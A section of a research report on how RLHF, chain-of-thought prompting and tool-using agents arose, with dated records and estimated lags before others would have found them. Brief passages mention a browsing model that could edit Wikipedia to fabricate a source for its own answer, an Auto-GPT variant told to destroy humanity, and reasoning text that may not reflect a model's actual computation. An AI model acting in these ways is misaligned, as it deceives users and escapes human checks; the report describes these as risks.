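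Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and in 2018 started the team that produced Ziegler and colleagues' paper. He then left for DeepMind, where he co-wrote the Sparrow paper. Christiano took over the OpenAI team, and when he left at the start of 2021, Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, succeeded him. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI in 2021 and included Amodei and Tom Brown, who had also co-written the 2017 paper. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) credits both men with contributions.

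People who change employers bring more knowledge than a paper can convey. They know which settings failed, how to instruct the people doing the comparisons, and that the project is worth two years of work. Staff movement therefore shortens the gap between laboratories more than publication alone would.

| Work | Date | Connection to the 2017 paper | Separate discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | May 2018 | Cited it, but their own project dated from 2016 | Partly, for translation |
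| Gao and colleagues | August 2018 | Cited it, and thanked Fürnkranz, who had worked on preferences earlier | Partly, for summaries |
| Jaques and colleagues | July 2019 | No shared authors | No, because they did not learn a reward from judgements |
| Böhm and colleagues | September 2019 | Gao was a co-author and knew it | Yes, for language, relative to OpenAI's version |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | Shared Christiano, Brown and Amodei | No |
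| Ouyang and colleagues | March 2022 | Leike had taken over the team | No |
| Bai and colleagues | April 2022 | Amodei and Brown were founders of Anthropic | No |
| Sparrow, DeepMind | September 2022 | Irving came from the OpenAI team | No |

Böhm and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper, but Gao had cited it a year earlier with another of the Darmstadt authors, Iryna Gurevych, so the omission does not show that they were unaware of it. Nobody on the list is therefore known to have reached the general method without having read about it. The Darmstadt and Heidelberg groups are still some evidence that others would have found the idea, because each had its own route to it. The Heidelberg group had a translation project that needed a better reward, and the Darmstadt group had a colleague who had studied preferences for years.

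Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar point in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that by the time of ChatGPT no other laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF pipeline, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff were the same people. DeepMind's Sparrow is a counterexample, but his reason for excluding Anthropic also applies to DeepMind, so the three assistants of 2022 are best treated as one discovery published three times.

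### How long the field would have waited

No source gives a range for either lag, so the ranges here are this report's own estimates. They assume that the six people who wrote the 2017 paper work on other things until 2020 and do not share the idea, and that OpenAI's language team never forms. Everyone else still has the older work on preferences and the same language models.

The general method trains a neural policy using a neural reward model learned from people's judgements. Its design lag was probably between one and three years. The lag is about one year if Kreutzer and colleagues would have done the same work in 2018 without the 2017 paper, which is plausible because they were reacting to the failure of their own ratings experiment. It is closer to three years if the 2017 result encouraged them to keep going, since the method might then have had to wait for something like Böhm and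 colleagues' paper or a little later.

The design lag for applying the method to a large pretrained language model was probably between one and four years, counting from September 2019. Böhm and colleagues lacked only a large language model as the policy and a penalty to keep it from drifting, and both were public. Their paper and Ziegler and colleagues' appeared less than a month apart, but a single gap of a month gives a 95 per cent interval for the mean wait of about a week to more than three years. No laboratory without ties to the original team is known to have published a general assistant trained this way by the end of 2022. This is weak evidence for a long wait, because OpenAI had published its method and some of its code, so other laboratories had less need to invent their own.

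The function lag is shorter, probably between zero and two years from InstructGPT in March 2022, if the job is to make a language model follow instructions. OpenAI had already offered instruction-following models trained only on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people for the model to imitate. According to a commenter on Christiano's account, Google also tuned its LaMDA chatbot without RLHF in early 2022. Whether demonstrations work as well as RLHF depends on experiments that compare the two directly. If they don't, a company whose chatbot embarrassed it in public would have had a strong reason to look for a better method, and the parts were available. The two-year upper end allows time for that search.

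### A safety project that became a product method

Christiano worked on RLHF to make future AI systems safer. He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI system do what people want was to have people judge its actions and train it on the judgements. He expected this method to fail eventually, for example when people could no longer tell whether an action was good, but he wanted it working so that researchers could study those failures and improve on it. Ziegler and colleagues likewise presented learning rewards from language as a way to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks".

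The university groups had narrower aims. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted cheap feedback for translation, and Böhm and colleagues wanted to train a summariser without reference summaries. Böhm's group suggested that the idea could also help with translation and dialogue, but as a better reward for each separate task. OpenAI and DeepMind had started from tasks that only human judgement can define, which include following instructions in general. If the Darmstadt paper had come first, researchers might have spent some time improving one application after another before anyone trained a general assistant.

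The safety motive also affected the date. Christiano says that his team did the work before it mattered commercially and that others would have done it once it did. If he is right, people who cared about a distant problem funded several years of development that a company looking for products had little reason to fund. By 2022 the work served both safety and commercial purposes. Bai and colleagues reported that training their models to be helpful and harmless improved them on almost all standard language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues described following the user's intention as progress on alignment. Christiano and Habryka later disagreed about how much the work sped up AI as a whole.

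*InstructionCP* (2024) lists three successors to RLHF that need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a loss built from the Bradley–Terry formula. A variant called IPO drops the assumption that each answer has a score, and KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. These methods came out of work on RLHF, so they cannot show how soon a substitute would have appeared without it. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic had already replaced people's comparisons about harmfulness with judgements by a model that followed written principles.

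Since late 2024 developers have also relied heavily on rewards that a program can compute, such as a reward for correctly answering a mathematics problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model mainly on such rewards, then added a stage in which reward models fitted to human preferences scored its answers to general requests. As of 2026 large developers publish few details of their training, but human preferences probably still supply part of the reward where no program can check an answer, such as for tone or whether to refuse a request.

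## Chain-of-thought prompting: the dated record

Unlike RLHF, which took its developers several years and tens of thousands of human judgements, chain-of-thought prompting takes a few typed sentences and doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone with access to a capable model could have discovered it. Players of a text adventure game did so in July 2020, weeks after GPT-3 appeared. Google researchers measured the effect and named it 18 months later.

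### One problem, answered directly and in steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the technique with a word problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. They first showed the model a similar problem about tennis balls, followed only by its answer, 11, and the model replied that the cafeteria had 27 apples. They then replaced the bare answer with a worked one: Roger starts with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model followed the same pattern, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer.

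Writing out the steps helps because a transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once for each token it produces, usually a word or part of one. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if its first token has to be the answer, all the arithmetic must happen within them. Each token of working adds another pass, which can use the text from earlier passes. After 20 tokens of working, the answer can depend on a chain of about 2,000 layers, with the partial results stored in the text. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, compares this text to a working memory, which the model otherwise lacks.

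Extra passes through the model are not enough by themselves to improve its answers. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed before answering, it did no better than when it answered at once. The dots added passes but left no partial results for the model to read. Asking for the explanation after the answer didn't help either, so the steps apparently do more than remind the model of relevant facts.

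Gwern offers a simple model of why the steps matter. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, it solves a problem of *n* steps with probability

p^n

A model that gets 90 per cent of its steps right solves 59 per cent of five-step problems, and one that gets 99 per cent right solves 95 per cent. Spelling out the steps raises *p*, the accuracy per step, because each step is easier than the whole problem. A weak model that gets 60 per cent of its steps right would still solve only 8 per cent of five-step problems, so writing out the steps would help it little.

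The errors that Wei and colleagues examined by hand fit this model fairly well. Of 50 wrong solutions, 23 were almost correct, with one slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Of 50 right answers, two came from faulty reasoning that reached the right number by chance. The written steps may also differ from what happens inside the language model, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026).

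### Worked solutions as training data

Researchers had trained models to write out their working before anyone used prompts to get them to do so. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model from scratch to explain its steps in words as it solved algebra problems, and Wei and colleagues credit them with pioneering the idea. In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a larger collection of worked solutions, called GSM8K, which became the standard test of grade-school word problems.

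Both groups needed people to write out a large set of solutions in full, which is expensive, and a model trained on either set learned to solve only one kind of problem. By 2017, the idea that a model should write out its working had been published, but nobody yet had a model that would do it on request.

### AI Dungeon, July 2020

At the end of May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. OpenAI's researchers tested it mainly by showing it a few solved examples and asking for the next answer straight away. Tested this way, it got most multiplication problems wrong.

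That summer AI Dungeon, an online game in which a language model continues a story from what the player types, offered a version that ran on GPT-3. Gwern credits the discovery to players of this game and early users of OpenAI's own service. They found that the model could solve sums it usually got wrong if they had a fictional character work through the problem in conversation.

Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the surviving evidence. It includes screenshots from the anonymous forum 4chan, where players asked Holo, a wolf deity from a series of Japanese novels, to do arithmetic. It also includes two tweets of 17 July 2020 by a user called KaryoKleptid, who had the model break problems into steps and check candidate answers one by one. Another user had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. The title of one 2020 entry includes a score of 69 per cent on a test of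 word meanings, so at least one user was measuring results.

The fullest account from that summer is Zachary Robertson's *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020). To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, he first asked it to split the task into two parts. He then used one copy of the game to pick the next number and another to keep the running total, passing results between them himself. GPT-3 managed small additions but struggled with large ones, and he had to discard two of its replies. Robertson called the idea "un-original" but said his implementation was the first he knew of.

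In the comments, one reader reported trying similar prompts in AI Dungeon and getting nothing as impressive. Another warned that the most widely shared demonstrations would be the ones that best hid how much of the work the human was doing. For example, a player who replies "check that step again" has told the model that the step is wrong. The 2020 record is therefore strong evidence that people had found the technique, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

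The episode became widely known in April 2026, when the journalist Alex Reisner wrote about it in The Atlantic and claimed that the AI industry was merely copying the players' trick. According to *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's summary of the article, Robertson presented his work in September 2020 without realising its importance and had largely forgotten it until someone reminded him.

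Some retellings have the dates wrong. Nolan, in *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did*, dates the players' discovery to 2022 and Google's paper to January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* gives 2022 and 2023. Both still place the players first only because they also misdate Google's paper, which came out as a preprint in January 2022. Dating the discovery to 2022 would also lengthen the wait after GPT-3's release from about seven weeks to about two years.

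### Prompt writers and scratchpads, 2021

In February 2021 Reynolds and McDonell, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, turned these experiments into a method and credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid. They explained that asking for an immediate verdict limits the model to a single pass, and that the model needs "scratch space", as a person does in an exam. They argued that nobody had to guide each step, because GPT-3 had already learned many procedures and needed only a cue to use one. One of their cues was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

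Reynolds and McDonell also warned that if a model commits to an answer early, the reasoning that follows will only rationalise that answer. They proposed ending the reasoning by inserting the words "Thus, the correct answer is". Their paper already contained most of what made the 2022 papers famous, except the benchmark scores.

Their one scored experiment was on French-to-English translation, which they chose because time and budget were limited, and they ran it on two of the smaller versions of GPT-3. For step-by-step prompts they only printed examples. One defines f(x) as x times x and asks for f(f(3)). After the cue, GPT-3 wrote out some steps and answered 27 instead of 81. Had they scored such prompts on the smaller models, they would probably have found no benefit, because Wei and colleagues later found gains only at around 100 billion parameters.

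Other researchers tried related ideas that year. Gregor Betz and colleagues had GPT-2 elaborate on a logic problem before answering it, and reported an improvement even in that much smaller model. In November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, had models predict what a computer program would output. The models did better when they first wrote the intermediate results line by line, in what the group called a scratchpad.

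### The scores of 2022

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight in the prompts for nearly all their arithmetic questions. Their headline result came from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in April 2022, so the result dates from a revision of the January preprint.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. A second prompt then extracted the answer, much as Reynolds and McDonell had suggested. With a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, the phrase raised the score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent.

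| Model and method | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on worked solutions | 33% |
| The same, with a second model to check the solutions | 55% |
| PaLM, eight examples with answers only | 17.9% |
| PaLM, eight worked examples | 56.9% |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, question only | 10.4% |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, eight examples with answers only | 15.6% |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
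| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, eight worked examples | 48.7% |

The introduction to Kojima and colleagues' paper gives PaLM's score with worked examples as 58.1 per cent, but their results table gives 56.9, which agrees with the 57 that Wei and colleagues report. By either figure, eight examples in a prompt did slightly better than an expensive round of training with a checker. For the instruction-tuned GPT-3, eight examples without working added only about 5 points, while the phrase "Let's think step by step" added 30.

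Wei and colleagues also found that the wording mattered little. Three of them wrote separate sets of worked solutions, one of the three added a terser set, and further sets were drawn at random from GSM8K's training data. Every set beat the standard prompt by a wide margin. This matters for the discovery rate because many users could stumble on an idea that works in many wordings. So from October 2021, anyone with access to a large enough model could have copied eight solutions from GSM8K and seen the effect.

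### Who had read whom

Most of the papers from 2021 and 2022 have links to one another, although they look like a cluster of independent discoveries. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both the scratchpad paper and Wei and colleagues' paper. Wei and colleagues also thank Jacob Austin, Aitor Lewkowycz and Henryk Michalewski, who also co-wrote the scratchpad paper, for helpful discussions. Kojima and colleagues set out to simplify Wei and colleagues' method, and their second author, Shixiang Shane Gu, worked in the same Google team.

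Citations also link the players to Google, but only weakly. Reynolds and McDonell cite the players, and Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell, but only for the point that results vary with the examples in a prompt. Wei and colleagues present their method as a combination of two other ideas, training on worked solutions and prompting with examples, which they could have combined without the game forum. Gwern says that academic groups "rediscovered" the technique, which fits the citations better than Reisner's charge of copying, though neither account is proven.

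It is also hard to tell whether the players made several discoveries or one that spread quickly. The earliest reports come from people who used the same game in the same month and read some of the same forums, and Robertson didn't claim the idea as his own.

### A fast discovery and a slow uptake

KaryoKleptid's tweets came about seven weeks after the GPT-3 paper. Ling's paper had been available for three years, but before GPT-3 the public had no model large enough for the technique to work well on arithmetic, so the discovery rate must have been close to zero. OpenAI built GPT-3 for other reasons, but within weeks the rate was high, because many people were trying out a capable model for fun and many wordings of the prompt would work.

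Uptake took much longer. The technique took 18 months to get from the players to the paper that made it standard, and wide use came later still. Gwern writes that by 2023 it was normal to train models on text of this kind, which led to the models that now reason at length without being prompted to.

Part of the delay came from access, since OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell thank the company for letting them use it. Most benchmarks also required an immediate answer, which hid the effect. Gwern speculated that models seldom show their working unprompted because people seldom do so in the text that the models learn to imitate. Gwern had also publicised the players' trick, but most machine learning researchers did not look for results on enthusiasts' websites or game forums.

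A shortage of tests explains less. MultiArith had existed since 2015, so someone with access to GPT-3 could have scored step-by-step prompts on it in 2020. The gain might have been smaller then, because the GPT-3 that Wei and Kojima tested had been trained further to follow instructions, and Robertson's experience suggests that the original took a lot of effort to prompt.

Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, draws a lesson for AI risk from this delay. OpenAI had released a model much more capable than its researchers' tests had shown, and the research community took more than a year and a half to find out. If that is right, testing a model before release may not reveal everything users will get it to do.

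### What the academic version added

If the innovation was asking a model to work in steps, the players have the better claim, and Reynolds and McDonell had already explained the technique and found a reusable phrase. But a researcher who read all of this in 2021 would still not have known whether the technique worked, for which models, or whether the human in the conversation was supplying the answers. Wei and colleagues answered these questions with a prompt that stayed the same throughout the test, so the objection to Robertson's demonstration did not apply to theirs.

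Their finding about scale was also new. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly, and even large models gained little on problems that needed only one step. This explained why people who tried the idea on a small model might have given up. It also showed that a larger model might have abilities that ordinary tests missed, which gave companies a reason to run more of these experiments on their biggest systems.

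The name and framing probably also helped the idea spread. Players had described it as a way of talking to characters, Reynolds and McDonell as a style of "prompt programming", and Nye's group as a way of predicting what programs do. Wei and colleagues presented the same behaviour as a general method for reasoning, and tested it on arithmetic, common sense, dates, coin flips and instructions for a robot. Their affiliation made researchers more likely to pay attention, although nobody can say how much of the uptake it explains.

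The measured version was therefore the one that changed what other researchers did, and in that sense it was the more important contribution. It was also fairly easy to make. Nobody had to train a model or write more than a few examples. The main requirements were access to a very large model and a reason to take the idea seriously.

### How long each version would have waited

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, because no source gives any. There are two originators to remove, and the first is the earliest players. If they had never shared what they found, and everyone else had had the same access to GPT-3, the design lag for the bare technique would probably have been between a few days and six months. It could have been as short as a few days because many people were experimenting and many wordings work. The upper limit is six months because the reports of July 2020 may all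 go back to one forum thread.

Suppose instead that the players post as they did, but Wei and his eight coauthors at Google work on something else in 2021 and 2022. The design lag for a measured, general version was probably between two months and a year, counting from January 2022. The scratchpad paper and GSM8K were both public by then. In April 2022 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind published a test of adding explanations to prompts, though they put the explanation after the answer, where Wei and colleagues found that it did nothing for arithmetic. But 18 months had already passed without anyone publishing such a paper, which suggests a longer wait. At a constant discovery rate, that gap implies a mean wait of at least five months and sets no upper limit, but the rate was almost certainly rising as more groups acquired large models.

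The function lag was zero for solving school mathematics problems, because OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 with its checker had reached 55 per cent on GSM8K three months before the preprint. The lag was about as long as the design lag for improving a model's answers to many kinds of question without further training, because no equally good substitute is known from that time. Even OpenAI's system wrote out its working in words, so it replaced the prompt but not the written steps.

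## Tool-using agents: the dated record

Chain-of-thought prompting lets a model build on text it has already written. A tool-using agent also builds on text from other programs, such as search results or a calculator's output. Between December 2021 and March 2023, companies, universities and hobbyists released at least eleven systems that people now count among the first AI agents. So many releases in fifteen months are some evidence that no single group mattered much, but the evidence is weaker because some of the systems had little in common beyond being called agents.

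### How the loop works

A language model only produces text, so it cannot search the web or run a program itself. Developers get round this by connecting it to ordinary software in a loop:

1. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the word "search" followed by a query.
2. The software recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the search.
3. The software adds the result to the text that the model is working from.
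4. The model continues from the longer text, writing either another request or an answer for the user.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's chatbot of that name corrected an outdated age for the tennis player Rafael Nadal. The model first drafted a reply saying that he was 31. Before the user saw it, the model wrote a marker meaning "send this to the tools", followed by the query "Rafael Nadal's age". The software passed the query to a calculator, a translator and a search system. Only the search system returned a result, which gave his age as 35. The software added this to the text, and the model wrote a corrected reply with a different marker that sent it to the user. The model could have sent another query instead, but the developers capped the number of queries to prevent an endless loop, at four in one example.

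### Eleven systems in fifteen months

OpenAI's WebGPT came first, in December 2021. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with ten commands, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. The model learned the commands from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest with a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56 per cent of the time. The project grew out of the work on human feedback, and Nakano and colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting it.

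Some of the ideas in WebGPT were older. In 2017, Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues trained programs to control web browsers, and in September 2021 Leonard Adolphs and colleagues described a system that answered questions by running a series of searches. Nakano and colleagues cite both in the WebGPT paper.

Google's LaMDA paper came out a month after WebGPT. To teach the model to use its tools, Google had crowdworkers look up its claims and rewrite its replies, which produced 40,000 annotated turns of conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues cite WebGPT, but they cannot have built their system in response to it, because pretraining their largest model took nearly 58 days, longer than the gap between the papers. LaMDA is therefore the clearest independent discovery of the loop in the cluster.

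In April 2022 a Google group published SayCan, which used a language model to control a robot. The language model proposed actions, and a second model re-ranked them according to what the robot could do in its surroundings (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, *ReAct*, 2022). In July another Google project, Inner Monologue, fed reports of what had happened back to the language model.

In May, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, described a small network, the router, trained to send each request to the most suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or a general language model. It was also trained to pick out the numbers and operations in a sentence and pass them to the calculator. After training only on one-digit sums, it got nine-digit sums right every time, whereas GPT-3 alone solved only 9 per cent of five-digit sums. The calculator's answer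 could go straight to the user, so the system did not need a model that read results and then decided what to do next. AI21 was already testing a version with a few partners.

Three weeks later, in *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) trained a language model to write calls to a search engine or a calculator as ordinary text. They contrasted their method with SayCan, so they knew of at least that system.

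ReAct, in October 2022, added reasoning to the loop. Shunyu Yao, a Princeton researcher on an internship at Google, had worked on language models that play text games. He and his colleagues prompted Google's PaLM with one to six worked examples in which a person's thoughts alternated with actions. The model works from a context that holds everything so far. Each action is added to the context along with the observation it brings back. A thought produces no observation and only adds to the context, so the model can use it to plan or to detect that something went wrong.

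Adding thoughts helped most in long tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71 per cent of tasks, compared with 45 per cent for the best version without thoughts. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia pages, ReAct scored 27.4 per cent, slightly below the 29.4 per cent for chain-of-thought prompting without tools. Yao and colleagues cite WebGPT, SayCan and Inner Monologue, but not LaMDA, MRKL or TALM. They describe ReAct as, to their knowledge, the first system to combine reasoning and action in this way.

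In the same month, Ofir Press and colleagues published a similar method, in which a model asks itself follow-up questions and a search engine can answer them. In November 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published *PAL*, which has a model turn word problems into programs. The problem about Roger's tennis balls becomes code that sets the starting number to 5 and the number bought to 2 × 3, and a separate program runs the code and returns the answer. Four days later another group published Program of Thoughts, which had the same basic design. That is too short a gap for one group to have copied the other, so this is the clearest case of multiple discovery in the cluster, although both methods had a common source in chain-of-thought prompting.

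At Meta, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, reduced the need for human demonstrations. They had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. For example, dividing 400 by 1,400 helps a model predict "29%" in a sentence about exam results. The condition for keeping a call was

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

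Here L⁺ is the prediction error on the following words when the model is given the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of the errors with no call and with a call that returns nothing, and τ is a threshold. The model fine-tuned on the calls that passed solved 40 per cent of the problems in one arithmetic test, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. But it could make only one call for each input, and could not use one tool's output as another's input.

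In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services during a conversation. The same month Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT, which kept prompting GPT-4 to work towards a goal the user had set.

| System | Date | What happened to the tool's result | Link to earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | December 2021 | The model read it and chose its next command | Cited earlier work on browsing and search |
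| LaMDA | January 2022 | The model read it and could search again | Cited WebGPT, but was under way before it appeared |
| SayCan | April 2022 | The robot acted, and a second model judged what was possible next | From Google, like LaMDA |
| MRKL | May 2022 | It went to the user or to another module | Unclear |
| TALM | May 2022 | The model used it to write its answer | Contrasted itself with SayCan |
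| ReAct | October 2022 | The model read it, reasoned and chose its next action | Cited WebGPT and SayCan |
| PAL and Program of Thoughts | November 2022 | It was the answer | Both built on chain-of-thought prompting |
| Toolformer | February 2023 | The model read it, with one call at most | Cited WebGPT, LaMDA, TALM, ReAct and PAL |
| ChatGPT plugins | March 2023 | The model read it and continued the conversation | OpenAI had built WebGPT |
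| Auto-GPT | March 2023 | The model read it and set itself another task | ReAct and tools based on it were public |

### One idea or several?

All eleven systems connect a language model to something outside it, most of them through text. If that connection counts as the idea, it appeared even earlier. Yao and colleagues mention SimpleTOD, a 2020 dialogue system that used a language model to decide when to call other software. On this view, the idea was common knowledge among people building chatbots by 2020, and the design lag for any later group was close to zero.

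But a more specific description excludes much of the cluster. In WebGPT, LaMDA and ReAct, the model reads a result and can change its next request in response. MRKL did not require that step, and PAL and Program of Thoughts left it out. Toolformer returned the result but did not let the model act on it with another call. Schick and colleagues saw this as a limitation and said that the ability to refine a search, as in WebGPT, might be crucial for some uses.

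The field got a common name later, in February 2023, when the survey *Augmented Language Models* (2023) grouped this work under its title and treated reasoning and tool use as two abilities that researchers could add separately or together. By April, Konwinski's *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023) had grouped Toolformer, ReAct, MRKL, PAL and Auto-GPT as systems that take actions and "autonomously decide their own goals". That description fits Auto-GPT fairly well but not PAL, which wrote one program for each question it received. Papers still group these systems together. For example, *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026), on agents for optimisation problems, cites MRKL beside several later tool-using systems.

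The cluster is best understood as one simple idea, the loop, which at least two groups found, and several different ideas about what to do with it. Kuhn's objection to lists of discoverers of energy conservation applies here, because anyone who knows the modern agent can find pieces of it in all these papers.

The estimated wait depends heavily on the definition. If any language model that writes requests to outside software counts, there were two rivals in the year after WebGPT. MRKL is one, and LaMDA and TALM are safest treated as the other because both came from Google. That gives an estimated mean wait of six months, with a 95 per cent interval from under two months to four years. If only the full loop counts, LaMDA is the only clearly independent rival, and the upper end of the interval rises to 39 years.

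A result from Toolformer suggests that WebGPT could have come sooner. Schick and colleagues found that training models to use tools began to help at about 775 million parameters, roughly the size of a GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019, so groups willing to fine-tune did not need large models. ReAct, by contrast, relied on prompting. It was the worst of four prompting methods on versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and became competitive only at 540 billion. Its prompted loop could hardly have come much before 2022, because few researchers had access to models of that size.

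### What the outside builders changed

Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to other software, in October 2022. It included a ready-made ReAct loop, so programmers could use the method without reproducing the paper. In a link-blog entry, *17th March 2023*, Willison (2023) reports that Matt Webb found this surprisingly easy and effective. Webb also noted that OpenAI had just cut the price of its ChatGPT model by 90%, which matters for a program that calls the model many times for each task.

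According to Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, Richards began Auto-GPT on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He uploaded it on 30 March, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March and must have been working on them for longer than a week, so Auto-GPT cannot have prompted OpenAI to give ChatGPT tools. The loop Auto-GPT used was already more than a year old.

Richards's Auto-GPT added a program that wrote the next prompt. A user stated a goal, and the software had GPT-4 divide it into tasks, attempt one, look at the result and decide what to do next. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI, which kept a running list of tasks, appeared at about the same time. It is unclear whether the two men worked independently, but GPT-4 and the price cut had made the experiment attractive to many people. Without Richards, someone would probably have released a similar program within weeks.

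The outside builders had more effect on adoption and framing. LangChain made a research method available to programmers within months, and Auto-GPT eventually collected more than 157,000 GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark), according to OpenUK's *Toran Bruce Richards*. Less than a month after the upload, ETCentric ran the headline *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023). Researchers had long used "agent" for any program that acts in an environment, and *Augmented Language Models* had predicted "significantly more powerful agents" in February. But the word now suggested a program that worked for its user unsupervised.

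### Assistants with tools and autonomous agents

The laboratories had mostly presented tools as a way to improve answers. Nakano and colleagues wanted more accurate answers, and Thoppilan and colleagues wanted a chatbot whose claims people could check. In this framing, a person makes a request, the model may look something up, and the person decides what happens next.

The framing affected what the systems could do. WebGPT could send searches and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues noted that a model could, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and argued that more capable models should face a higher burden of proof before getting access to the web. Yao and colleagues confined their experiments to Wikipedia and a simulated shop. Auto-GPT, by contrast, could browse the web, write files and run code on its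 user's computer, and one user set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity.

Autonomy was also hard with the models of 2023, because errors compound over the steps of a task as they do in written reasoning. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, a task of 20 steps succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. An agent that notices a failed search and tries another does better than this, but agents often failed to notice. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct frequently got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. An assistant that makes one or two searches has fewer chances to go wrong, and its answer is read by a person who may catch mistakes.

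Products from 2025 onwards use both framings. ChatGPT works as an assistant with tools when it searches the web before answering a question. The agent framing applies to OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025 to carry out tasks in a web browser, and Anthropic's Claude Code, released a month later to edit and test software. In July 2025 OpenAI brought much of Operator into ChatGPT, so ChatGPT now offers both. In practice the two differ mostly in settings, such as how many steps the model may take before a person checks its work and what it may change without permission.

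Researchers also use both. *ToolDial* (2025) defines a tool-augmented language model as one that answers a user's query, and tests whether it asks for missing information as a good assistant should. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still describes the loop in ReAct's terms of thought, tool call and observation. Auto-GPT itself has become more conventional. Belcic's IBM page *What is AutoGPT?* describes it as a platform for automating complex workflows.

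### Estimates for the two lags

No source gives a range for any of these lags, so the ranges in the table are this report's own estimates. They assume that the people removed would have worked on other things and not shared the idea, while everyone else had the same models at the same prices. Each lag starts on the date the originators published.

| Idea | Originators removed | Design lag | Function lag |
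|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained to request outside information and choose its next step from the result | WebGPT's authors | 1 month to 1 year | None for most factual questions |
| A prompted loop of reasoning and action that works on many kinds of task | ReAct's authors | 1 month to 1 year | None to 6 months |
| A program that pursues a user's goal by prompting itself | Richards | A few days to 6 months | None if a person can write the next prompt |

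The first design lag is short because LaMDA appeared a month after WebGPT. The upper end allows for the possibility that Google might have kept its system private for longer if no rival had been published. The function lag is zero because researchers had already built systems that fetched relevant documents before the model started its answer, and these could handle many of the same questions.

Without ReAct, Press and colleagues' method would have supplied a prompted loop for answering questions almost at once. The range allows for a longer wait because it might have taken time for someone to apply that method to games and shopping. The function lag depends on how much the thoughts contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in tasks like ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather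 than to mixing reasoning with action. If that is right, a loop without thoughts could have served the same function with well-chosen examples. That is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' own comparison, in which both versions used the same examples and the one without thoughts did much worse.

The third row has the shortest design lag and the weakest evidence, because it rests on BabyAGI, whose independence is uncertain. A person typing each new prompt could already do most of what Auto-GPT did, probably more reliably, so the function lag is zero unless the purpose was to remove the person. In that case it equals the design lag, since no other method would have let the program run unattended.

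## What happened when discoverers were cut off, died or kept a method secret

Wars have sometimes cut scientists off from research abroad, and sudden deaths have sometimes deprived a field of a leading scientist. Economists have measured the effects of both. In AI, the nearest equivalent is a company that shows what a new method can do but keeps the method secret.

### The First World War

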